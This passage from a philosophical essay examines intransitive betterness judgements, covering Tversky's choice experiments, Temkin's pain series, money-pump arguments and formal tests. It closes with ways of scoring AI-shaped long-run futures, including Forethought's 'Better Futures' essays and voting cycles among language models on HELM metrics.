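| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Tversky showed the chances as shaded parts of a disc, which made the chances in neighbouring gambles hard to tell apart. Someone who ignores small differences in chance will pick the larger prize whenever she compares neighbours, but will pick e over a, where the difference in chance is obvious. Tversky tested eighteen Harvard undergraduates in a preliminary session and selected eight who had leaned this way. Each then chose from each of the ten pairs twenty times, and most showed the predicted cycle in their majority choices.

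The sample was tiny and he had selected it for the effect, so the experiment shows at best that some people choose this way. Even that is uncertain, because Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalysed the data in 1985 with a more suitable statistical test and found a significant violation in only one of the eight subjects.

Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober raised a more basic problem in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011). A person's preferences can always be transitive but change from one occasion to the next. Suppose that a third of the time she ranks three options x, y, z, a third of the time y, z, x, and a third of the time z, x, y. She then prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x, each two-thirds of the time. Her majority choices form a cycle, although her preferences were not cyclical on any occasion.

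To rule out such a person, we need stronger data. Any transitive ranking of the three options can agree with at most two of the three preferences in the cycle, so the three proportions can't add up to more than 2. If she made each choice in the cycle 80 per cent of the time, the sum would be 2.4, which shifts between transitive rankings could not explain. Regenwetter and his colleagues applied tests of this sort to Tversky's data and reconsidered more than twenty other studies. They found that many of the results were consistent with transitive preferences.

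These experiments mostly concern choices between gambles or other goods, not judgements about which outcome is better from an impartial point of view. Work on aggregation comes closer to testing such judgements. Besides the study by Cowell, Fleurbaey and Tungodden discussed earlier, *Population Ethical Intuitions* (2022), by Lucius Caviola, David Althaus, Andreas Mogensen and Geoffrey Goodwin, reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants. Participants favoured populations with a higher total of well-being and also populations with a higher average. Some judged it better to add suffering people to an already miserable world if this raised the average. Participants' preference for the higher total grew stronger when the researchers prompted them to reflect.

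The last finding gives some support to people who explain away resistance to adding. But the participants did not work through a pain series one pair at a time, and someone can prefer larger totals and still refuse to trade torture for discomfort. A direct test of Temkin's claims would have to ask the same people, repeatedly, about every neighbouring pair and about the two ends of the series, with specified intensities and durations.

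Such a study could show whether individuals hold the conflicting judgements and which, if any, they revise on reflection. This would matter because Temkin's case for the Standard Views depends largely on how compelling people find them. But the study could not show which judgement is true. A cyclical ranking that everyone kept after reflection could still be a shared mistake, and betterness might have a structure that our preferences lack.

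### Whether the intuitions can all be right

Temkin holds that the two Standard Views conflict only if "better than" is transitive. Nebel finds a conflict among our judgements that does not depend on Transitivity. He considers series that combine good and bad experiences, and uses the principle that any outcome better than a good one is also good. We can build such a series by adding the same pleasure to every outcome in the pain series. The pleasure should be large enough to make the combined outcome good when the pain is barely noticeable discomfort, but not when it is a year of torture. A few months of great happiness might be enough, for anyone who thinks it outweighs any amount of such mild discomfort.

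With the pleasure added, E100 is good. Each outcome in the series is better than the next, so if anything better than a good outcome is also good, then E99 is good, and so is every outcome up to E1. But E1, the year of torture, is not good. So some outcome in the series that is not good must be better than one that is. This follows from the judgements about neighbours and about which outcomes are good, without Transitivity.

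A defender of cycles could reply that to be good is to be better than some neutral outcome. The principle about goodness would then be a special case of Transitivity, and they could reject it for the same reasons. But it is strange to prefer an outcome that isn't good to one that is, and many people who are unsure about Transitivity would be reluctant to accept such a preference. I think Nebel's argument is the most effective reply to Temkin that relies on intuitions, because it makes the steps look suspicious to people who aren't already committed to Transitivity.

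Horta concludes that our intuitions are inconsistent and uses this to challenge Temkin's moral realism, the view that there are moral truths that don't depend on what anybody thinks. Horta argues that intuitions are our only access to such truths. If they are inconsistent, then either the moral truth is also inconsistent, which he finds hard to conceive, or the intuitions fail to track it, in which case we have nothing to support the claim that it exists.

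Temkin is willing to accept the first possibility. Whether morality is vague, incomplete or even inconsistent, he writes, "depends on facts about the normative realm, not on what is useful for us." He adds that nothing can force a person to give up an inconsistent set of views. Horta responds that this leaves us without guidance about which views to accept, and that for many people the intuitions in favour of consistency, simplicity and Transitivity are stronger than the one about torture and mosquito bites. Kagan (2015), in *The Costs of Transitivity*, takes a similar position on most of the examples. He agrees that the judgements conflict but is not inclined to deny Transitivity, although one example involving infinity troubles him.

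The dilemma for realists is less severe than Horta suggests. A realist can say that some intuitions track the truth and others do not. We have no independent measure of goodness with which to tell them apart, but Huemer proposes trusting abstract principles over judgements driven by aversion. Temkin can reply that the Second Standard View is also a principle people accept on reflection, and that their certainty about torture is not obviously a failure of imagination.

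## Choosing when rankings change with the alternatives or run in a circle

Even if some options really are ranked in a cycle, people still have to choose, and they often use a method that depends on Transitivity. Temkin describes a buyer who has narrowed her search for a car to seven models. Price, reliability, comfort, handling and looks all matter to her, and she can't say exactly how good each car is, but she finds it easier to compare two at a time. She test-drives A and B, decides that A is better, forgets about B and compares A with C. After six comparisons, one car is left.

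She can safely forget about B only if no car she has yet to try is worse than B but better than A. Transitivity rules out such a car. Without transitivity, the result can depend on the order of the test drives. Suppose there are only three models and they form a cycle, so that she prefers A to B and B to C, but C to A.

| First comparison | Winner | Next car | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | C | C |
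| B and C | B | A | A |
| C and A | C | B | B |

She ends up choosing whichever car she tries last. Temkin comments that she has no more reason to discard B for being worse than A than to discard A for being worse than C.

The order matters more in the pain series. Under the earlier rule, the smaller total of pain is better if two intensities differ by 50 or less, and the milder pain is better if they differ by more. If she starts at E100 and works back, each new pain beats the last, and she ends up with E1, the year of torture. If she starts at E1 and works forwards, the torture beats everything up to E51 but loses to E52, which beats all the rest, so she ends up with a pain of intensity 49 for about two quadrillion years. Any of the hundred pains can win. For example, E30 wins if she starts with E29 and goes backwards round the circle to E30.

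Transitivity alone does not make the method safe if some options are incomparable. Suppose that U is better than V, and that W is incomparable with both. If the buyer compares U with W, she may keep W because she has to keep something, and then exchange W for V for the same reason. She ends up with V after discarding U, which is better. To avoid this, she should discard an option only when another one beats it. If the ranking is transitive and the number of options is finite, at least one option survives, and every discarded option is beaten by a survivor. If the options form a cycle, each is beaten by another, so none survives.

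### Better given a set of alternatives

Handfield thinks that much of the threat disappears if we treat "better than" as relative to a set of alternatives, rather than as a relation between just two outcomes. On his proposal, Transitivity applies within each set, so if x is better than y given the set q, and y is better than z given q, then x is better than z given q.

Temkin's cycles are consistent with this rule. In one version of the Mere Addition Paradox, the original people are slightly better off in A+ than in A. A is better than B given {A, B}, B is better than A+ given {A+, B}, and A+ is better than A given {A, A+}. Each verdict is relative to a different set, and none of these sets contains all three outcomes, so the rule does not let us combine the verdicts.

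Handfield calls betterness *super-transitive* if, whenever x is better than y and y is better than z given a set of alternatives q, x is also better than z given any other set r in which we might compare them. Even this principle would not let us combine Temkin's three verdicts, because both of its premises must come from the same set. The car buyer assumed something stronger still, that she could combine a comparison of A and B on their own with a comparison of C and A on their own.

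If she may not combine verdicts from different sets, she may not be able to rely on the asymmetry of "better than" either. Handfield calls betterness *super-asymmetric* if no change in the alternatives can reverse a verdict. Suppose that A, A+ and B are all available and that one of them is uniquely best. If it is A, then A is better than A+, which is the reversal described earlier. If it is B, which Handfield finds especially plausible because B has the highest total well-being, then B is better than A, which is also a reversal. If it is A+, then A+ is better than B, which reverses the verdict we reach when those two are the only options.

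Anyone who accepts the cycle of pairwise verdicts and wants to keep Transitivity within the set of three must accept a reversal, a three-way tie or some incomparability. Suppose all three are comparable and A is better than B given all three. If A is also better than A+, that is a reversal. If not, A+ is at least as good as A and hence better than B, which is also a reversal. The same reasoning applies to the other two pairwise verdicts, so the only transitive ranking without a reversal is a three-way tie.

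Someone who has found apples better than bananas and bananas better than carrots in one context can't infer that apples are better than carrots in another. Handfield regards this as a serious limitation, but he thinks that Temkin overrates the inference and that losing Transitivity within a set would be much worse. Transitivity within a set guarantees that at least one available option is not worse than any other, so our choices can be consistent with our judgements.

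The car buyer can even keep her method of comparing two cars at a time, as long as she asks which is better given all seven on the market. But she then has to keep all seven in mind during every test drive, when the method was meant to let her forget most of them. If somebody buys one of the cars before she has finished, she may have to start again.

### The same outcome in a different set

Voorhoeve reaches a similar result by counting an outcome as a different one when it appears in a different set of alternatives. He illustrates this with a view he calls Aggregate Relevant Claims. On this view, everyone we could help has a claim, which is stronger the more she would gain and the worse off she is now. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim that competes with it. We should satisfy the greatest sum of relevant claims, weighted by strength.

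Suppose we can cure one young person of a terminal illness, save 10,000 people from a considerable impairment, or save several billion from a very slight one. The claims of the billions are relevant when they compete only with those of the 10,000, but irrelevant when we could save the dying person.

| Available options | What to choose |
|---|---|
| One person, 10,000 | The 10,000 |
| 10,000, billions | The billions |
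| One person, billions | The one person |
| One person, 10,000, billions | The 10,000 |

The choices from the three pairs fit a single ranking, even though they look like a cycle, if they reflect which outcome is better and we record whether the claims of the billions are relevant. Saving the billions when their claims are relevant is best, followed by saving the 10,000, saving the one person, and saving the billions when their claims are irrelevant.

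Temkin objects that after such moves, Transitivity no longer applies to the outcomes we began with, which leaves difficulties much like those of rejecting it. He suggests that the main loss may be that we can no longer find the best option by comparing pairs whose members are fixed independently of the other alternatives.

Voorhoeve answers that Transitivity does apply to the new outcomes. It implies, for example, that saving the billions when their claims are relevant is better than saving them when their claims are irrelevant. This comparison makes sense even though nobody could ever choose between the two. We can also still find the best option by comparing pairs. In the series that runs from one dying person to a vast number of people with headaches, if only the first nine groups have relevant claims, then each group from the second to the ninth is better to save than the one before.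 The first is better to save than any group after the ninth, so the ninth is best. Voorhoeve thinks Transitivity matters mainly because it prevents cases where every option is worse than some other.

There has to be some limit on how finely we describe outcomes, because if each new set of alternatives automatically produced new outcomes, no judgements could violate Transitivity. Voorhoeve therefore counts a difference between outcomes only if the moral view in question treats it as a ground for choice. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) similarly treats two outcomes as the same if rationality requires us to be indifferent between them. He considers someone who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. Perhaps staying at home is cowardly only when the alternative is mountaineering. If so, we should treat staying at home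 as a coward and staying at home without being one as different outcomes, because the cowardice matters.

Katz ends his article *On Larry Temkin's Rethinking the Good* by worrying that moral reasoning would stop abruptly if Temkin were right, because Transitivity is so closely connected with logical consistency. Temkin replies to him and other critics in *Rethinking Rethinking the Good* (2015) and maintains that genuine comparisons are still possible on the Essentially Comparative View.

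John Cusbert, who also thinks that the view leaves room for Transitivity, raises a problem about decisions. We usually assume that we should choose the outcome with the most goodness, but this assumption has to change if an outcome's goodness varies with the set of alternatives. Cusbert considers several ways of changing it and argues that Temkin wavers between two of them. One natural suggestion is to choose whatever is best given all the options we have now.

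This suggestion gives odd results when we choose in stages. With all three of Voorhoeve's options, saving the 10,000 is best. But suppose we must decide whether to treat the dying person before we choose between the other two groups. If we don't treat her, so that we can save the 10,000, only the 10,000 and the billions remain, and saving the billions is now better. If we then save the billions, we have let someone die to spare other people a very slight impairment, which is the choice the view was supposed to rule out. If we foresee this, we will save the dying person, although we thought it better to save the 10,000. We can avoid both results by holding that the dying person's claim still makes the claims of the billions irrelevant after it is too late to help her. But then the value of our present options depends on options we no longer have.

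### Paying for what you could have kept

Philosophers usually discuss choices made in stages by imagining a series of trades. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, traces the best-known argument against cyclic preferences to a 1955 work by Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes. Gustafsson retells their example. A dean has three contracts on his desk:

| Contract | Post | Salary |
|---|---|---|
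| A | Full professor | $5,000 |
| B | Associate professor | $5,500 |
| C | Assistant professor | $6,000 |

You prefer A to B and B to C because in each case the more prestigious post pays only slightly less. But you prefer C to A because C pays a lot more. You start with A. You pay the dean $20 to exchange A for C, another $20 to exchange C for B, and a third $20 to exchange B for A. You now have the contract you started with and $60 less. The dean can repeat these trades, which makes you a *money pump*.

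This argument is about preferences, but an outcome can be better without anybody preferring it. To draw a conclusion about value, we also need the premise that someone who cared only about which outcome is better could rationally prefer the better of any two. If betterness ran in a circle, such a person's preferences would too. Huemer thinks one of the judgements behind the three trades must be mistaken, because each trade seems reasonable given those judgements. Voorhoeve reports that Temkin denies that being open to exploitation is enough to make someone irrational, and Voorhoeve sympathises with him.

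The simplest reply to the argument is that you should look ahead. If you know which offers are coming, you can work backwards from the last. At the third offer, you would pay to exchange B for A. Accepting the second offer therefore means ending up with A and $60 less, while refusing it means keeping C and having paid $20. You prefer C, so you will refuse the second offer. Accepting the first offer then gets you C for $20, which you prefer to A, and you pay only once.

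Gustafsson accepts this reply but shows that the dean can do better. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020) had already presented a pump for people who look ahead. In the version in Gustafsson's book, you hold A and know from the start that you will get the following offers.

| Offer | If you accept | If you refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | You keep A, pay $20, and the dealing ends | You get offer 2 |
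| 2 | You exchange A for B, and the dealing ends | You get offer 3 |
| 3 | You exchange A for C, and the dealing ends | You keep A for nothing |

At offer 3, you would take C. At offer 2, you are therefore choosing between B and C, and you would take B. At offer 1, you are therefore choosing between B and A less $20, and you prefer A less $20. So you pay the dean $20 for a contract that you could have kept for free by refusing all three offers.

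An earlier kind of pump repeated any offer that you refused. Working backwards also led to a loss there, but the reasoning assumed that after an irrational choice you would still choose rationally and expect to go on doing so. It is hard to see why rationality should require that expectation. Gustafsson's version avoids this assumption because each choice that backward reasoning recommends ends the dealing. Suppose you could reach offer 3 without any irrational choice. You would then still be rational and would take C, so it would have been irrational to refuse B at offer 2. So you can't reach offer 3 without an irrational choice. By similar reasoning, you can't reach offer 2 without one either, so it is irrational to refuse offer 1.

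The same device works for cycles of any length, including the series of pains. Suppose you face E1, the year of torture, and know that you will get a hundred offers, of which you can accept only one. The first is to settle for the torture plus one mosquito bite. The others are to exchange the torture for E2, E3 and so on up to E100, the barely noticeable discomfort. At the last offer, you would take E100, because it is better than torture. At the offer before that, you would take E99, because refusing would lead to E100, which is worse. The same reasoning applies at each earlier offer, back to E2. At the first offer, refusing would therefore lead to E2, so you accept the torture and the bite, which are together better than E2. You could have avoided the bite by refusing every offer, and the torture by refusing all but the last.

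### Plans and rankings made at the start

A person could escape by making a plan and sticking to it. Before offer 1, she resolves to refuse everything and keep A. At offer 3, she refuses C even though she prefers it to A. In *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), Rabinowicz grants that nobody can exploit such a resolute person, but denies that rationality requires resoluteness. He suggests that rationality applies to actions one at a time, not to whole sequences. Gustafsson also rejects this escape. He assumes that whether a choice is rational depends only on what can still happen, a principle he calls Decision-Tree Separability. At offer 3, only A and C are still possible, so the resolute person is turning down the one she prefers.

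A post on the forum LessWrong, *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, objects that Gustafsson seems to assume that people have no memory. It complains in part that the victim treats each choice as her last. That is true of the dean's first scheme but not of the one with an upfront fee, whose victim considers every offer before she starts. Decision-Tree Separability also allows her to remember the offers she has refused, provided that they do not affect what it is rational to do now. One can still ask why they should not affect it, since plans would be of little use if people reconsidered them from scratch at every step.

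Instead of making a plan, she might rank all the possible results at the start. Because her preferences are cyclic, every result is worse than some other, so she can't choose the best. But she can use a weaker rule, which excludes an option only if another option beats both it and everything it beats. The rule permits A, B and C but excludes A less $20, because A beats both it and B, the only option it beats. If she avoids any choice that may lead to an excluded result, she will refuse to pay the upfront fee. Gustafsson calls this *self-regulation*.

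He replies first that the argument about the upfront fee still applies. If she refuses the fee, she will end up with B, which she likes less than A minus $20. His second reply is a pump that self-regulation cannot stop. Suppose she holds a ticket with equal chances of A, B and C. She can pay $20 now to keep the ticket and end the dealing. If she refuses, the draw takes place, and she can then pay $40 to swap the contract she draws for the one she prefers to it. Whichever contract she drew, she would pay. Refusing now therefore gives her equal chances of the three contracts minus $40, and she would rather have the same chances minus $20. So she pays the $20, although she could have kept the ticket for nothing by refusing both offers. Self-regulation can't help her because it would rule out both of the results she can expect.

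The pump with the upfront fee also threatens views on which betterness is transitive within every set. Suppose that when everything is available, the ranking from best to worst is A, A less $20, C, B. By offer 3, only A and C remain, and given those two, C is better. If the person's ranking changes as options disappear, she would take C at offer 3. The only possible results at offer 2 would then be B and C, and if B is better given those two, she would take B. She would therefore pay the fee at offer 1. If she instead keeps using her original ranking, she refuses all three offers and keeps A without paying. But her choice between the remaining options would then depend on options that are gone, which violates Decision-Tree Separability.

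Defenders of the Essentially Comparative View have an unusual reason to allow this. They already believe that an outcome's value can depend on alternatives that will never come about, so it is a small further step to say that it can depend on alternatives that are no longer available. The drawback is that they would then have to know the history of a choice, as well as the present options, to say which option is better.

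Handfield thinks money pumps give us a reason to prefer incomparability to cycles. Suppose someone holds an apple, can't rank it against an orange, and can't rank a slightly smaller apple against the orange either. She might exchange the apple for the orange and then the orange for the smaller apple, ending up with less than she started with. But she can avoid this loss by keeping what she has unless the alternative is better, which never requires her to act against her preferences. To avoid such a loss, someone with cyclic preferences almost certainly has to turn down something she prefers.

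The money pump raises a further problem, beyond the complaint that cycles leave us with no best option. Temkin already accepts that every option in a cycle may be worse than another. He can explain why neither A nor C is best by saying that each has something different in its favour. But A less $20 has nothing in its favour compared with A. Cyclic judgements can therefore lead a careful person to an outcome she has no reason to prefer to another she could have had. Temkin would have to accept this or agree that we should sometimes choose the worse of two outcomes to stick to a plan.

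### The odd-numbered and even-numbered pains

Huemer has another argument against cycles, which involves no trades and no fees. Suppose you must suffer either all of the odd-numbered pains in the series (E1, E3 and so on up to E99) or all of the even-numbered ones (E2, E4 and so on up to E100). We can match the two collections in two ways:

| Odd-numbered pain | Partner in the first matching | Partner in the second matching |
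|---|---|---|
| E1 | E2 | E100 |
| E3 | E4 | E2 |
| E5 | E6 | E4 |
| … | … | … |
| E99 | E100 | E98 |
| Better member of every pair | The odd-numbered pain | The even-numbered pain |

In the first matching, each odd-numbered pain is better than its partner, so the odd-numbered collection seems better. In the second, E100 is better than E1, E2 is better than E3, and so on, so the even-numbered collection seems better. But the two collections can't each be better than the other. Huemer thinks the most likely mistake is the judgement that torture is worse than E100. Without that judgement, the second matching no longer favours the even-numbered pain in every pair, and the odd-numbered collection is better.

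The argument assumes, in place of Transitivity, that if we can match the parts of two collections so that one collection has the better part in every pair, that collection is better as a whole. This is much weaker than adding up value, since it doesn't depend on how much better anything is. But it assumes that the ranking of two parts stays the same whatever surrounds them, which opponents of addition have reason to deny. Anyone who accepts Temkin's principle about spreading burdens thinly must deny it. In the example with 1,010 people, each dispersed burden is better than the concentrated burden it replaces, but a thousand dispersed burdens are worse than a thousand concentrated ones.

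The second matching is also doubtful for a more specific reason. According to Temkin, E100 is better than E1 because torture badly damages a life and barely noticeable discomfort hardly affects it. That is a good reason when the choice is between those two alone, but somebody who suffers all the even-numbered pains also has two years of near-torture in E2, eight years of something almost as bad in E4, and so on. Her life is ruined anyway, and replacing E1 with E100 does not prevent that. A defender of cycles can therefore accept the first matching, reject the second, and conclude that the odd-numbered pains are better.

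This reply fails if each pain belongs to a different person. Suppose fifty people will each suffer one pain. In outcome O, they suffer the odd-numbered pains. In outcome P, each person suffers the pain numbered one higher than hers in O, so O is better than P for everybody. In outcome Q, each suffers the pain numbered one lower than hers in O, except that the person who has E1 in O suffers E100, so Q is better than O for everybody. P and Q contain the same fifty pains and differ only in who suffers which, so from an impartial point of view they seem equally good.

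If P and Q are equally good, they should compare in the same way with O, but Q is better than O and P is worse. This result is uncomfortable for Temkin, because no life contains more than one of the pains, but it is not a contradiction, because the Essentially Comparative View allows the Principle of Like Comparability for Equivalents to fail. Huemer's original argument avoids this principle by comparing the same two collections twice, but it needs the assumption about parts and wholes. In either version, a defender of cycles has to reject something most people find plausible.

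### What a computer found about weaker forms of Transitivity

The last possibility is to give up only part of Transitivity. Parent and Benzmüller (2024), in *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL*, tested this on the Mere Addition Paradox with Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs. They entered the claims that A is better than B, that A+ is at least as good as A, and that B is better than A+. One of the program's tools searched for a proof that the claims are contradictory, and another searched for a small set of possible worlds in which all three are true.

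In Parent and Benzmüller's system, a ranking of possible worlds determines what is obligatory. "A is better than B" means that if one of the two is to come about, A is permitted and B is forbidden. They tried three rules for deriving obligations from the ranking. Under the first, what is permitted depends on which worlds are best, and a world is best if it is at least as good as every other relevant world. The second differs only in counting a world as best if no relevant world is better than it. The third, from the philosopher David Lewis, does not require that there be a best world. The table shows whether the three claims about A, A+ and B are consistent under each rule and each condition on the ranking.

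| Condition on the ranking of worlds | At least as good as all | None better | Lewis's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | consistent | consistent | consistent |
| Transitive, and every pair comparable | inconsistent | inconsistent | inconsistent |
| Transitive | inconsistent | inconsistent if there are finitely many worlds | inconsistent |
| Interval order | inconsistent | inconsistent | inconsistent |
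| "Better than" is transitive, but "equally good" need not be | consistent | inconsistent if there are finitely many worlds | consistent |
| No cycles of "better than" | consistent | consistent | consistent |

An interval order allows "equally good" to fail to be transitive because of small differences that don't register, as with the skin stimulations in Persson's example. This weakening does not help. Ruling out only cycles is enough to make the three claims consistent under every rule. Parent and Benzmüller conclude that we can weaken Transitivity instead of abandoning it. (Their summary credits the weaker condition that only "better than" is transitive with the same success under every rule, but their table of results has it failing under the second rule when there are finitely many worlds.)

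Under the second rule, full Transitivity is compatible with the three claims if there is an infinite series of better and better worlds. The program found a contradiction for up to seven worlds, and Parent and Benzmüller proved by hand that infinitely many are needed. They doubt that an infinite series is a good way out of the paradox, because if there is no best world, everything counts as obligatory under this rule, including things that contradict each other.

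The results depend partly on letting A, A+ and B each be true in several possible worlds. If each stands for a single outcome, the rankings already conflict with the transitivity of "better than". A is better than B and B is better than A+, so transitivity would make A better than A+, but A+ is at least as good as A. The rankings can still satisfy the weaker condition that there are no cycles, because A and A+ can be equally good. A is then the only one of the three that isn't worse than another, so it is the clear choice for someone who considers all three at once.

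The car buyer's method would still fail. If she compared A with A+, found them equally good and kept A+, she would then choose B over A+ and end up with B, although A is better than B. And if the original people are even slightly better off in A+ than in A, so that A+ is better than A, the three outcomes form a cycle and the claims are no longer consistent with a rule against cycles.

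## Scoring futures shaped by AI on separate dimensions

Unlike the car buyer, who weighed price, comfort and reliability without numbers, philosophers who compare long-run futures often use numbers because they want to know how much better one future is than another. AI features heavily in this work because it could create vast numbers of digital minds and lead to earlier settlement of other star systems. Anyone who scores such futures must choose the dimensions and a rule for combining the scores, and the dispute over Transitivity is relevant to both choices.

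### Value as a product of factors

In August 2025 the research organisation Forethought published *Better Futures*, a series of essays. In one of them, *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) ask how much value humanity might miss out on even if it survives. They give extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future, at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, a value of 1. A future has a value of 0.5 if having it for certain is exactly as good as an even chance of the best feasible future or extinction. They call any future above 0.5 "mostly great".

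Their main claim is that a future in which everyone is rich, free and content could still fall far short. It might be much smaller than it could have been. Society might treat digital minds as property and leave them much worse off than necessary. Or it might give them votes and, as they multiplied, hand them control, which would be a disaster on views that give special importance to human values. A future full of blissful "happiness machines" would be excellent if only experience matters, but nearly worthless if well-being also requires knowledge, friendship or autonomy.

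Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that value is the product of many factors, so a single flaw can greatly reduce it. In their toy model, each factor is an independent random number between 0 and 1. With five factors, which matches their figures, the average value is 0.03, a future at the 75th percentile has a value of 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile has a value of 0.48. Only about one future in 65 reaches 0.24, half the value at the 99.9th percentile.

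Multiplying penalises uneven scores. Four factors at 1 and one at 0.1 average 0.82, but their product is 0.1. Five factors at 0.82 have the same average and a product of 0.37. How much a factor contributes therefore depends on the others, as in Moore's organic unities, but the ranking is still transitive.

The model illustrates the claim about flaws but doesn't prove it. Moorhouse and MacAskill support the claim by analogy with wealth, and with people whose lives go well in every way except for chronic pain or severe depression. The result also depends on the assumption that the five factors are independent. If they always rose and fell together, for example because a wise society gets all of them right, the average value would be 1/6 instead of 1/32. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the next essay in the series, adds that people can still be likely to hit a narrow target.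 Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, but aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them.

### Ceilings on good and bad futures

Moorhouse and MacAskill consider only moral views that satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, including Transitivity and the requirement that any two prospects be comparable, which excludes cyclic rankings. Their definition of the best feasible future also depends on this restriction, because outcomes ranked in a cycle have no 99.99th percentile.

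Within these limits, they ask whether a ceiling on value would make a mostly great future easier to reach. Without a ceiling, value depends mostly on scale. They estimate that humanity could affect 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal civilisation confined to the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of the possible value. A ceiling on the value of the whole universe changes little. Other civilisations probably exist, and humanity's contribution is tiny by comparison, so the value it adds is nearly linear, as any smooth curve is over a small stretch. Tarsney and Thomas's results about background populations rest on similar reasoning.

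A ceiling on the difference humanity makes can have more effect, but the result depends on how we combine goods and bads. We can score goods and bads separately on a curve that approaches the ceiling, or subtract the bads first and apply the curve to the balance. In one example, option (a) produces 10 units of good and 1 of bad, and option (b) produces 5 units of good and none of bad. The figures below use the curve n/(n + 3) from the discussion of ceilings.

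| | Goods and bads separately | Balance of goods over bads |
|---|---|---|
| (a) 10 good, 1 bad | 0.77 − 0.25 = 0.52 | 0.75 |
| (b) 5 good, 0 bad | 0.63 | 0.63 |

Treating goods and bads separately makes (b) better, and using their balance makes (a) better. Moorhouse and MacAskill find separate treatment more natural, but it makes small amounts of suffering extremely important. Suppose one happy solar system gets a future halfway to the ceiling, and bads count in the same way as goods. Then a civilisation that fills the affectable universe with flourishing lives, but contains one solar system's worth of misery, has a value below 0.5. Using the balance is strange in a different way, because a million galaxies of good and a million of bad cancel out, and adding one happy solar system then makes the whole future mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that on most plausible views, few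 of the futures we could reach are mostly great.

### Three futures and four rules

The rule for combining scores can matter more than the scores themselves. Suppose AI could lead to one of three futures. In F1, a vast civilisation spreads through space, but its members have mediocre lives and little say in how it is run. In F2, the members of a smaller civilisation are very happy, and AI systems make nearly all its decisions. In F3, the members of an even smaller civilisation have moderately good lives and govern themselves.

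| | Scale | Quality of life | Self-government | Sum | Sum with a ceiling of 7 per dimension | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 10 | 2 | 3 | **15** | 12 | 60 |
| F2 | 6 | 7 | 1 | 14 | **14** | 42 |
| F3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 13 | 13 | **80** |

Each future is best on one of the three totals. If one future instead counts as better than another when it wins on most dimensions, F1 beats F2 on scale and self-government, F2 beats F3 on scale and quality, and F3 beats F1 on quality and self-government. The rule produces this cycle, since each future's scores are the same in every comparison.

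Using the sum, the capped sum or the product, we could score F1 before anyone had described F2 or F3. On Muñoz's view, we could fill in the row for F1, but the row might not combine into any overall number. On the Essentially Comparative View, we may need to know the alternatives before we can even fill in the row. Suppose that the people in F1 would also exist in F2, with far better lives. Someone who accepts a person-affecting view will count the low quality of their lives in F1 against it, but she will not do so if F2 would contain different people. She needs a scorecard for each comparison, or for each set of available futures.

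Adding a fourth future cannot change the order of the other three if we rank by any of the fixed totals. Under majority rule, it cannot change the result between any two of them, but it can change a ranking based on the number of wins. F1, F2 and F3 start with one win each. If we add F4, with scores of 5, 5 and 2, it loses to F1 and F2 but beats F3, so F1 and F2 now have two wins each and F3 still has one. On a person-affecting view that measures harm against the best available option, adding a future can reverse the order of a pair, as with A and A+ when B becomes available.

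Ordinary scorecards can produce such reversals without any unusual theory of value. Many divide each score by the best score any option gets on that dimension, so that the maximum on every dimension is 1, and then add the results. Suppose the fourth future instead scores 1, 1 and 10.

| | Total with three futures | Total with four futures |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 1.89 | 1.59 |
| F2 | 1.80 | **1.70** |
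| F3 | **1.97** | 1.47 |
| F4 | | 1.24 |

F4 ranks last, but adding it reverses the order of the other three futures, because its high score for self-government halves the value assigned to self-government in the others. A fixed scale for each dimension prevents this.

Moorhouse and MacAskill face the same difficulty when they combine moral theories instead of dimensions. They imagine being equally confident in three utilitarian views. One has no limit on value, one has a ceiling but no floor, and one has both a ceiling and a floor. If all three views assign 0 to extinction and 1 to the best feasible future, learning that the universe is a billion times larger than we thought would cut the weight of the unlimited view to less than a billionth, which they consider absurd.

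The choice of scale also affects decisions, as in their comparison of a safety-focused option with an upside-focused one. The safety-focused option offers a 90 per cent chance of a happy civilisation in our solar system, a 5 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 5 per cent chance of extinction. The upside-focused option offers a 70 per cent chance of the best feasible future, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of a dystopia. The expected values below use their illustrative values and take the worst feasible future as the dystopia.

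| View | Safety-focused option | Upside-focused option |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Ceiling and floor | 0.77 | 0.6 |
| Ceiling but no floor | 0.77 | −999.3 |
| Average | 0.53 | −332.7 |

On this scale, the view with no floor almost entirely determines the result. Moorhouse and MacAskill report that the two options score close to each other when they scale each view by how much value varies across outcomes, but that the upside-focused option scores far better when they build the scale by comparing the views in pairs.

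### Reporting scores without a total

One response is to publish the separate scores without a total. These scores still rule out some options. A future with scores of 9, 2 and 2 is worse than F1 on scale and self-government and no better on quality, so readers can reject it without weighting the dimensions. But each of F1, F2 and F3 scores lower than each of the others on at least one dimension, so the scores alone don't settle the choice between them.

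They also don't explain why no total is given. There may be a correct total that nobody has worked out, the futures may be incomparable, or they may form a cycle. These possibilities call for different behaviour. If the futures are incomparable, choosing any of the three is permissible. If they form a cycle, each is worse than one of the others, and discarding losers pair by pair is no safer than it was for the car buyer.

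Cycles occur on real scorecards. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) examines results from HELM, a Stanford project that measures language models on many criteria. For each subject in a test of general knowledge, the paper searches sets of three metrics, such as accuracy, running time and output length, for models that beat one another in a circle when each metric has one vote. One such cycle contains GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and Qwen1.5-14B. Because the paper looked for sets of metrics that produce cycles, its results are little evidence of how often a scorecard chosen in advance would contain one.

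### The case for a weighted sum

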